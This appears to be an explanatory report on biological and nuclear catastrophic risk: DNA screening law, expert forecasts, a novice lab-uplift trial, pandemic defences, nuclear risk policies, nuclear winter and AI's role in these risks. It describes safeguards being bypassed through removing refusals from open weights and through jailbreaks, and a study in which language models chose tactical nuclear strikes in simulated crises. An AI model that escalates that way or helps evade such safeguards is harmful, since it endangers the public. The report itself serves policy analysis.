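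A law could cover every supplier in the American market. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January that would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. Congress had passed neither this bill nor a related House bill by mid-November. In June, GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Amodei, Altman and several companies that make synthetic DNA signed it, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*. The DNA companies have a commercial reason to want a law. Screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack, whose company sells DNA, complains that a rival who skips it may win the customer.

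The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening of DNA orders compulsory in the European Union. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported in mid-2026 that full negotiations had not begun. According to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*, member states agreed a position on a companion directive, but it covers genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, not DNA orders. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024.

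American rules may influence suppliers abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt them to keep access to American customers. The argument is weaker for suppliers who sell mainly at home. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and ChinaTalk warns that buyers could order from whichever country is most permissive.

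One careless supplier can therefore do a lot of damage, but partial coverage still helps because a buyer has to find that supplier, and each failed attempt may bring them to the FBI's attention. This is a bigger obstacle for an impulsive amateur than for a patient group with good information. ChinaTalk recommends that the United States and China include screening in their AI talks, because it places little burden on AI developers and is relatively easy to verify.

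### Safeguards on AI models

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also use classifiers, separate programs that detect and block conversations about subjects such as biological weapons. These safeguards can stop a novice who asks for help directly. They work less well against someone who knows how to disguise a request, and they don't stop an expert who doesn't need help.

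Safeguards on AI models are weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's classifiers, and further training can remove its refusals, as in Esvelt's 2023 experiment. The developer can't recall the model once people have copied it. If open models reach the same ability as closed ones a year later, safeguards on the closed ones delay misuse by about a year. That delay is useful only if people use it to work on defences that don't depend on the AI companies.

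### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do. The table shows the median expert's answers.

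| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

The last two rows are for a different scenario from the 1.5% estimate. In those rows, the two measures remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the yearly risk. If the yearly rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% without the measures and 4% with them.

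These measures are much stricter than anything now in force. The experts had to assume that frontier models must have closed weights, that AI companies protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and that all major economies require screening. The 0.4% estimate is not reliable if capable open-weight models remain available. It also covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much screening alone would lower the risk.

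AI had already met the condition in the second row. Most participants expected this to take until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025 on a test made up of questions about laboratory problems. The true risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5%. When the experts imagined AI passing the test so early, they may also have imagined other abilities that would come with it. Answering questions about laboratory problems is also different from solving those problems at a bench.

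### What novices did with AI in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that difference directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

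Participants attempted five tasks that represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a long list. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

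AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

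So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about ten people in the AI group should have succeeded instead of five, but the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting this. It also gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so in that respect their job was easier.

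The novices may have failed partly because laboratory work is hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, according to an analysis of the chat transcripts by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models may fix these errors, though they could not so easily replace hands-on practice. A trial with mid-2025 models is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

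### How the results changed people's minds

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median prediction overall was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. Every group's median forecast was too high, but the groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

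The same people estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, the same as in the July study, although AI had passed the virology test by then. Their definition was also broader and included outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

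That is a small change for people who had overestimated AI's help so badly. Many probably thought the danger came mainly from trained scientists, or that newer models would soon do better. Parry and colleagues asked how the estimates would change if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk more than doubled, to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% that the earlier group of experts gave when they imagined half of non-experts making influenza.

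The two surveys therefore agree fairly well about how much danger would come from AI that could give novices the skills of a virologist. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models could not do this. The forecasters expected slow progress, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could easily be too low, since AI passed the virology test years before most of the earlier forecasters expected.

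### From epidemics to extinction

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, far fewer than COVID-19, which killed at least 7 million. Converting the figures above into estimates of existential risk requires guessing what fraction of such epidemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse. If one in a thousand did, cutting the yearly risk of such an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% would lower the yearly existential risk by less than one in 100,000.

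Screening and model safeguards might also reduce the risk of the worst pandemics by a smaller proportion, because they work best against novices, and a pathogen that threatened everyone would probably take more skill to make than influenza. A state weapons programme could employ experts, make its own DNA and run its own AI models. It might then lose control of what it had made, as the Soviet Union did at Sverdlovsk. But if future AI could design such a pathogen for anyone who asked, stopping novices would become much more important.

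Defences that work after a pathogen is released don't depend on who made it or why. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and would spend more on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations that also help in natural pandemics.

### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors usually notice a new disease when several people in one place fall ill with unusual symptoms. A disease that causes no obvious symptoms at first can spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981. Wastewater monitoring can reveal a spreading pathogen even if nobody is ill yet and it isn't on any watchlist.

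If infections double every three days, an alarm raised 15 days earlier comes when there are 1/32 as many infections. But wastewater monitoring misses places without sewers or regular sampling, and it may not detect the first few cases in a large city. It also helps only if officials believe the alarm and act on it, and they may hesitate to close airports because of an unfamiliar sequence in a sewage sample.

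### Masks and cleaner air

A good respirator works against almost any airborne pathogen, including new ones. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch. Air leaks in around the edges, so American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted N95 reduces the particles its wearer inhales by only 90%. Reusable rubber respirators can last for years. At an assumed price of $40 each, 30 million of them would cost $1.2 billion. Respirators don't protect against diseases that spread through food or insects, and people take them off to eat and sleep.

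Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can clean indoor air without anyone having to wear anything. In a well-mixed room, the steady level of virus is roughly

virus level = rate at which people breathe it out ÷ rate at which the room removes it

If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and new filters add the equivalent of six more changes, the removal rate rises from two to eight changes an hour and the level of airborne pathogens falls to a quarter. Clean air also protects people before anyone has detected an outbreak, while masks do so only if people wear them all the time. Cleaning the air offers less protection to someone standing face to face with an infected person, and trials in care homes have had mixed results.

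An outbreak shrinks if these measures together bring the number of people each case infects below one. Suppose masks and cleaner air each halve transmission, so that together they cut it to a quarter. If each case would otherwise infect three people, it now infects 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks and can end. If each case would otherwise infect eight, it still infects two, and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly.

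### Vaccines and the need for time

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first fully tested vaccines reached the public that December. Several governments now want to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Prototype vaccines for each family of viruses would help, because developers could adapt one instead of starting from nothing.

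Even a vaccine that is ready in 100 days would come too late if nothing else slows the disease. One infection that doubled every three days would become more than 8 billion in 99 days, if there were enough people left to infect. If masks, clean air and distancing stretched the doubling time to 12 days, there would be only about 320 infections after 100 days. A fast vaccine therefore helps far more in a country that already has these physical defences. Some attackers might also design a pathogen to escape existing vaccines, as researchers did by accident when they engineered a mousepox virus.

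### Surviving a far worse pathogen

Suppose a disease spread as easily as COVID-19 and killed half the people it infected. Most people could stay at home for some weeks, but only if others kept supplying electricity, water and food. If those workers also stayed at home, people would die of thirst and hunger as well as the disease. Good respirators for essential workers, stored near their workplaces, might do more to prevent a collapse than a larger number of ordinary masks for everyone.

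If a contagious disease took a year to cause symptoms, nobody would know to put on the respirators, and most people might be infected by the time the first patients died. The most useful defences would then be monitoring wastewater and keeping air permanently cleaner. Mirror bacteria might be harder still to defend against, since they could also infect crops. Filters could protect people inside buildings, but they would also need food that didn't come from ordinary fields.

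Nobody has measured how much any of these defences would lower existential risk, but a drill can test whether a country could use its stockpile of protective equipment in time. For example, a city can practise delivering the equipment to its power stations within a day. If the drill fails, the stockpile would not have protected the country in a pandemic, however likely a pandemic is.

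## Which measures lower nuclear risk, and by how much?

A nuclear war begins only when people who control a nuclear weapon use it. Nine countries have these weapons, and in each a small group of people could order an attack. Some measures aim to keep these groups from using the first weapon, some aim to stop a small nuclear war from growing, and others would help people survive the aftermath.

### Preventing the first use

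On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a huge Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training exercise on a computer connected to the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. The command later moved such tests to a separate site.

In a failsafe review, a government searches its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and procedures for ways that a false alarm, a broken part or a human error could lead to a launch, and then fixes what it can. The government doesn't need a treaty or foreign inspectors to do this, and it gives up no weapons. The United States announced such a review in 2022. But these reviews do little to prevent a deliberate attack.

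Governments can also warn one another before they test a missile or launch a satellite. The United States and Russia have agreed to do this, as have Russia and China, and the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests an agreement among all three. The warning has to reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norway told Russia about a research rocket, but the message never reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

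### Stopping escalation

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. An encrypted crisis communications network would connect the leaders of every nuclear-armed state, let several of them talk at once, and keep working after physical damage or a cyberattack. A leader could use it to explain that a strike was an accident, or to offer a ceasefire before the other side retaliated.

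The United States and Russia already run risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre assured the Kremlin that the higher US alert level was not directed at Russia. Such links work only if leaders answer and believe what they hear, and some governments have ignored their hotlines.

Governments could also avoid putting nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. An alert makes weapons ready to launch and harder to destroy, but it can look like preparation for an attack, so the other side may alert its own forces. For example, two rivals could agree in peacetime not to send out mobile missiles in the first days of a dispute.

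### What six policies might achieve

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the largest survey so far of experts on nuclear risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. Ten million people is about one in 800 of the world's population, so most such wars would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

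Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would lower that risk and how likely governments were to adopt it. The table gives the medians.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts / superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% / 10% |
| Failsafe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% | 15% / 7% |
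| Risk assessment of AI in nuclear command, with a moratorium on high-risk models | 20% | 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% / 4% |
| Treaty against producing more material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% / 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked |

If the six policies' effects were independent, the experts' estimates would imply a combined risk reduction of about 65%. The median expert estimated 50% for the whole package, perhaps because some of the policies overlap. For instance, a failsafe review and a phone call might both stop the same false alarm. Combined the same way, the superforecasters' separate estimates imply a 36% reduction, less than the 42% they gave for the whole package. The combined medians need not match the median for the package, since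 each median may come from a different person.

Adoption is the bigger obstacle. The median expert thought a $500 million campaign would raise the chance of a crisis network from 15% to 25%. The campaign would lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.125 percentage points (10% × 25% × 5%) on the experts' figures, and by about 0.012 points on the superforecasters' figures. Williams and colleagues warn against judging value for money this way, because wars that kill far more than 10 million people may account for most of the benefit.

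Preventing particular wars might reduce nuclear risk more than any of the six policies. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Scenarios with an invasion would then account for half of the total risk, and the risk without one would be about a third lower than the overall figure. If the forecasts are right, preventing an invasion could lower the risk by at most that third, since an invasion might also be a sign of hostility that would raise the risk anyway.

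### Why these are judgements

Nobody has tested whether any of these policies prevents nuclear war. Participants imagined a world with the policy and one without it, then reported the difference. Williams and colleagues asked them to count only what the policy itself would cause, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments, but people may find the two hard to separate. Even in 2045, the outcome will be weak evidence of who was right, because having no catastrophe would be consistent with forecasts of both 5% and 1%.

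The estimates behind these medians also varied widely. The middle half of experts' estimates for a crisis network ranged from a 10% to a 51% cut in risk. About 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it could slow a response and make American threats less credible. The experts came largely from the United States, western Europe and South Asia, with very few from Russia, China or the Koreas. The policies mostly favoured restraint, although some experts believe stronger arsenals would make war less likely.

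### How far apart forecasts of escalation can be

Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe a smaller study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which dealt with specific crises instead of the whole world. Thirty-six people, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters, took part in three one-day workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop covered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

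Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would climb from one step to the next:

1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against an American state.

They could also add shortcuts that skipped steps. Small differences at each step multiply into a very large one. Estimating every step at 10% gives a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the last, while estimating every step at 1% gives one in 10 billion.

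The actual disagreement was larger. For one crisis with China, estimates of the chance that it would lead to an attack on an American state ranged from about 1 in 11 to roughly 1 in 10<sup>21</sup>, a factor of 10<sup>20</sup>. Many of the participants who gave the smallest estimates probably just meant "this won't happen", but participants also disagreed about which route a war would take.

In the 2024 survey, the median expert's risk estimate was five times the median superforecaster's. Kwong and colleagues found no link between people's expertise and their estimates, but the estimates varied so widely that a fivefold difference would have been hard to detect. They regret using a different adversary at each workshop, which made it impossible to compare the groups directly.

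The participants did agree on a few points. In about two-thirds of cases, their figures implied that a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's first regional use. In theory, blocking the last steps before an attack on an American state was the best way to prevent one, but participants struggled to name practical ways to do this. Early alerts looked easier to target. Participants' figures implied that if an adversary alerted its forces, there was a 40–45% chance it would do so before 100 people had died.

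### From burning cities to famine

Blast, fire and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people, but famine could kill billions. That would require smoke from burning cities to reach the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. If a burning city creates a firestorm, rising hot air may carry soot above the clouds, where sunlight heats it and lifts it into the stratosphere. The soot could then spread around the world and cause nuclear winter, even in countries that took no part in the war.

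Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the best-known estimate of famine after nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated the climate effects of six amounts of soot, calculated the resulting harvests and fish catches, and estimated how many people each country could still feed. A war between India and Pakistan that used 100 small weapons and produced 5 million tonnes of soot would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. With 500 larger weapons and 47 million tonnes of soot, the number would be about 2.5 billion. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes would leave more than 5 billion without food.

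These figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops, so adaptation could save many people. But they also assume that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which governments might fail to do in a collapse.

Critics mostly dispute the assumptions about soot. In 2018, a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire after a small nuclear explosion in a city modeled on part of Atlanta. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, and the effect on climate was slight. Robock and his colleagues replied that the area contained too little fuel to represent a crowded Asian city and that the simulation ended too soon, but Reisner's team disagreed.

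Real fires give mixed evidence about nuclear winter. The bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not. Smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 stayed in the lower atmosphere, although Carl Sagan had warned that it might rise high enough to harm harvests in Asia. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere and lasted for months, rising as the sun heated it, much as nuclear winter models predict. The Canadian fires confirm that sunlight can lift smoke this way, but they put up well under a million tonnes of it and don't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

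*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found large uncertainties in the steps between the first explosions and the final effects on society. It called for better data on what would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and did not settle on a death toll. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

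Doubt about the soot is only partly reassuring. If the estimate of famine deaths from a war between the United States and Russia had a one in three chance of being right, and there would otherwise be no famine, the expected number of famine deaths would still be nearly 1.8 billion.

### Food and shelter after a war

People would first need protection from fallout. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. The dose rate one hour after the explosion would fall to a hundredth after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. People in a basement with two weeks' food and water could therefore avoid most of the danger, if the building was still standing.

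Feeding people in the following years is harder. People directly eat roughly 55% of the calories in the world's crops, and the rest goes to animal feed, fuel and other industrial uses. If harvests fell by half and people ate everything that remained, they would have about 90% of the crop calories they now eat, though they would lose most of their meat and milk. If harvests fell by 90%, they would have less than a fifth. Diverting animal feed to people might therefore prevent most deaths after a smaller war if countries kept trading, but not after the worst one.

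Farmers could also plant crops that tolerate cold. Yuning Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, modelled maize in 38,572 places. In their model, world production fell by 7% after a regional war and by 80% in the worst case. Switching to faster-maturing varieties raised production by about 10% compared with no adaptation, but farmers would need the right seed immediately, so the researchers propose storing it in advance.

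Other foods depend less on sunlight or warm land. Seaweed can grow in cool, dim water, and bacteria fed on natural gas can produce protein in factories. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated that seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. People could eat only part of it directly because seaweed contains so much iodine, and the rest would replace animal feed and biofuel crops. Nobody has expanded seaweed farms nearly that fast, and builders would need rope, boats and fuel during a disaster. A pilot project could at least test how fast one country can expand its farms.

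Some places might serve as natural refuges. Xia and colleagues found that Australia and New Zealand could feed their own people even in the worst case, although both rely on imported fuel and machinery and might receive many refugees. A purpose-built shelter with its own food could protect a few thousand people and the knowledge they need to rebuild. It would hardly change the number of deaths, but it might lower the chance of extinction if the climate turned out worse than modeled. Stored seed and tested food plans would help many more people, and would also help after a huge volcanic eruption.

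### Arms control since New START expired

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers ready for use. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both countries said they were keeping to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

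The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that President Trump ignored the offer. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, Trump calls the treaty a "bad deal", and his officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone makes no sense while China is expanding its arsenal. The day after the treaty lapsed, the Kremlin said that both sides wanted talks as soon as possible. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way. In late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026), a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should already have begun.

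Other parts of the system weakened too. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, that France plans a larger arsenal and that the United States is investing in a new missile defence system, the Golden Dome.

On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first summit between the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders first used that sentence in 1985, and the five oldest nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the Shenzhen statement contains no steps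 towards limits. In the 2024 survey, the median participant thought that summits between adversaries would not change the risk.

The dialogue could still be useful. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three countries, which would cover part of the policy that the survey's participants rated highest. Agreeing on limits will be harder. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and China has long insisted that those two make deep cuts first. Xi omitted that condition from his statement before the summit, but it is unclear whether he has dropped it. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 missiles and bombers ready for use, since it is unlikely to reach that number.

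New START's limits were too high to rule out a nuclear winter. They left the United States and Russia with about 3,100 deployed warheads in total, six times as many as in the Asian war that Xia and colleagues expect to leave 2.5 billion people without food. The treaty's main benefit was probably that each side knew what the other had and could plan without assuming the worst. In the 2024 survey, 25 experts considered a successor treaty. Their median estimates were that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20% and had a 20% chance of coming about.

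### Does deterrence lower the risk or postpone it?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable reply. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious, because no conquest is worth the loss of their own cities. On this view, deep cuts to arsenals could bring back wars between great powers. Scott Sagan replied that leaders act through armies and bureaucracies, which make mistakes, hide them and follow routines that nobody fully understands. Deterrence can't stop a war that starts by accident, and people disagree about what to conclude from eighty years without a nuclear war.

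Deterrence can make wars rarer and still do more harm than good if the remaining wars are bad enough. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a great-power war would start in 2% of years and kill 50 million people. With them, a war would start in only 0.2% of years but kill 2 billion. Expected deaths would rise from 1 million a year to 4 million. If food preparations cut the death toll of a nuclear war to 400 million, expected deaths would fall to 800,000 a year, fewer than without nuclear weapons. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about deterrence often disagree about how likely war is with and without nuclear weapons, and how many people it would kill.

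Whether postponing a war is enough depends on how long the danger lasts. If the annual chance of a war between the United States and Russia stays at 0.38%, the figure Shulman and Thornley report, the chance of war is about 11% over 30 years and 68% over 300. Someone who expects the acute risk period to end within decades can therefore accept deterrence as a temporary arrangement, but expecting it to last for centuries gives more reason to want the weapons gone. Abolition is also dangerous, because a country that secretly kept or rebuilt a few bombs could threaten all the others, and fear of this might start a race to rearm.

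Beliefs about deterrence did not reliably predict people's forecasts in the 2024 survey. Experts who considered deterrence fragile estimated somewhat higher risks than those who considered it robust, while superforecasters showed the opposite pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Both camps can support failsafe reviews and better communications, since neither weakens a country's ability to retaliate. They are more likely to disagree about launching on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's arrive. A country that waits for the first explosion can't start a war over a false alarm, such as a training exercise run on the wrong computer, but it may lose the missiles it keeps in silos. The United States and Russia could still retaliate from submarines, so they risk less by waiting.

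## How do AI, biological and nuclear risks affect one another?

A country can risk waiting out a possible false alarm only while its submarines stay hidden. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss whether future AI could reveal hidden submarines, for example by finding their faint traces in huge amounts of sensor data. A government that feared losing its submarines as well as its silos would have more reason to launch on warning. Progress in AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if every AI system did exactly what its owners asked. War and disease can also affect the risks from AI.

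### AI in nuclear warning and command

Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible missile launches. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is now modernising its nuclear command and communications, and that AI could improve how these systems process, check and present information. This might reduce false alarms. For example, an AI could compare a radar signal with satellite images and announced rocket launches within seconds, and tell officers that the signal probably came from a research rocket.

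The danger is that officers will trust the system too much. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando about alarms that people recognised as false. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, but the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. In September 1983, a Soviet system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he didn't because he reasoned that a real first strike would use far more missiles.

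Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system wrongly reports an attack on one day in 1,000, and a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm. An AI that removed 99% of the false alarms would still leave about ten for every real attack. Developers also have no real examples to train it on, because no country has ever launched a large nuclear attack.

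Orlando also describes growing pressure to decide quickly, because new missiles that fly very fast and evade radar could leave leaders as little as three minutes. Some experts have therefore proposed an AI version of Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation. With such a system, an enemy could not escape retaliation by destroying the command network, but if the system made a mistake, people might not be able to stop it in time.

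Governments have so far been cautious about nuclear uses of AI. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* reports that the Pentagon gives these uses low priority and is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But an AI with no control over weapons could still influence a launch decision if the president saw only its summary of the evidence.

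*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, gives some idea of how language models handle such decisions. Three models played against one another in simulated nuclear crises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79%. These figures are more useful than the 95%, which the article applies inconsistently to both strikes and threats. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. All-out nuclear war was rare, and GPT-5.2's two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents.

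Newer models have since replaced these, and a simulated war doesn't have the consequences of a real one. The results are still relevant because American military planners were using Claude every day by early 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Planners in a real crisis would also face deadlines, and GPT-5.2 became most aggressive under that pressure.

### Fear of a rival's lead

AI could also cause a war without having any role in military command. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments will see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because a country with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that made other countries' nuclear deterrents useless. Its rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call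 this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Fear of a rival's AI could lead a government to risk nuclear war. Suppose a government thinks a rival's superintelligence has a 40% chance of destroying its country. It could stop the project by bombing the rival's data centres, but bombing has a 15% chance of starting a nuclear war that would destroy the country anyway. Bombing would look safer to that government, but it would expose everyone else to a 15% chance of nuclear war, possibly because of a mistaken intelligence report about how far the project had got.

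In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that governments should make their threats to stop rival AI projects more predictable. Each side would explain in advance what would provoke it and how it would escalate, and would let others verify what its data centres were doing. The clearest trigger would be AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. Frontier data centres are hard to protect by putting them underground because they are large and give off a lot of heat. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

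Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a government that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks AI might improve itself within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. They add that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down.

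Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to a premature attack, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing a rival's AI. They blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, which would exist with or without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because a government that has publicly promised to attack may feel obliged to do so even when it is unsure what its rival is doing. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, RAND researchers describe several ways AI could lead to a major war but conclude that it is unlikely to do so.

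### AI and pathogens

How much AI helps a novice in biology depends on the task. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a large benefit for work at a computer. Novices attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison.

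About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices could have gotten more out of them.

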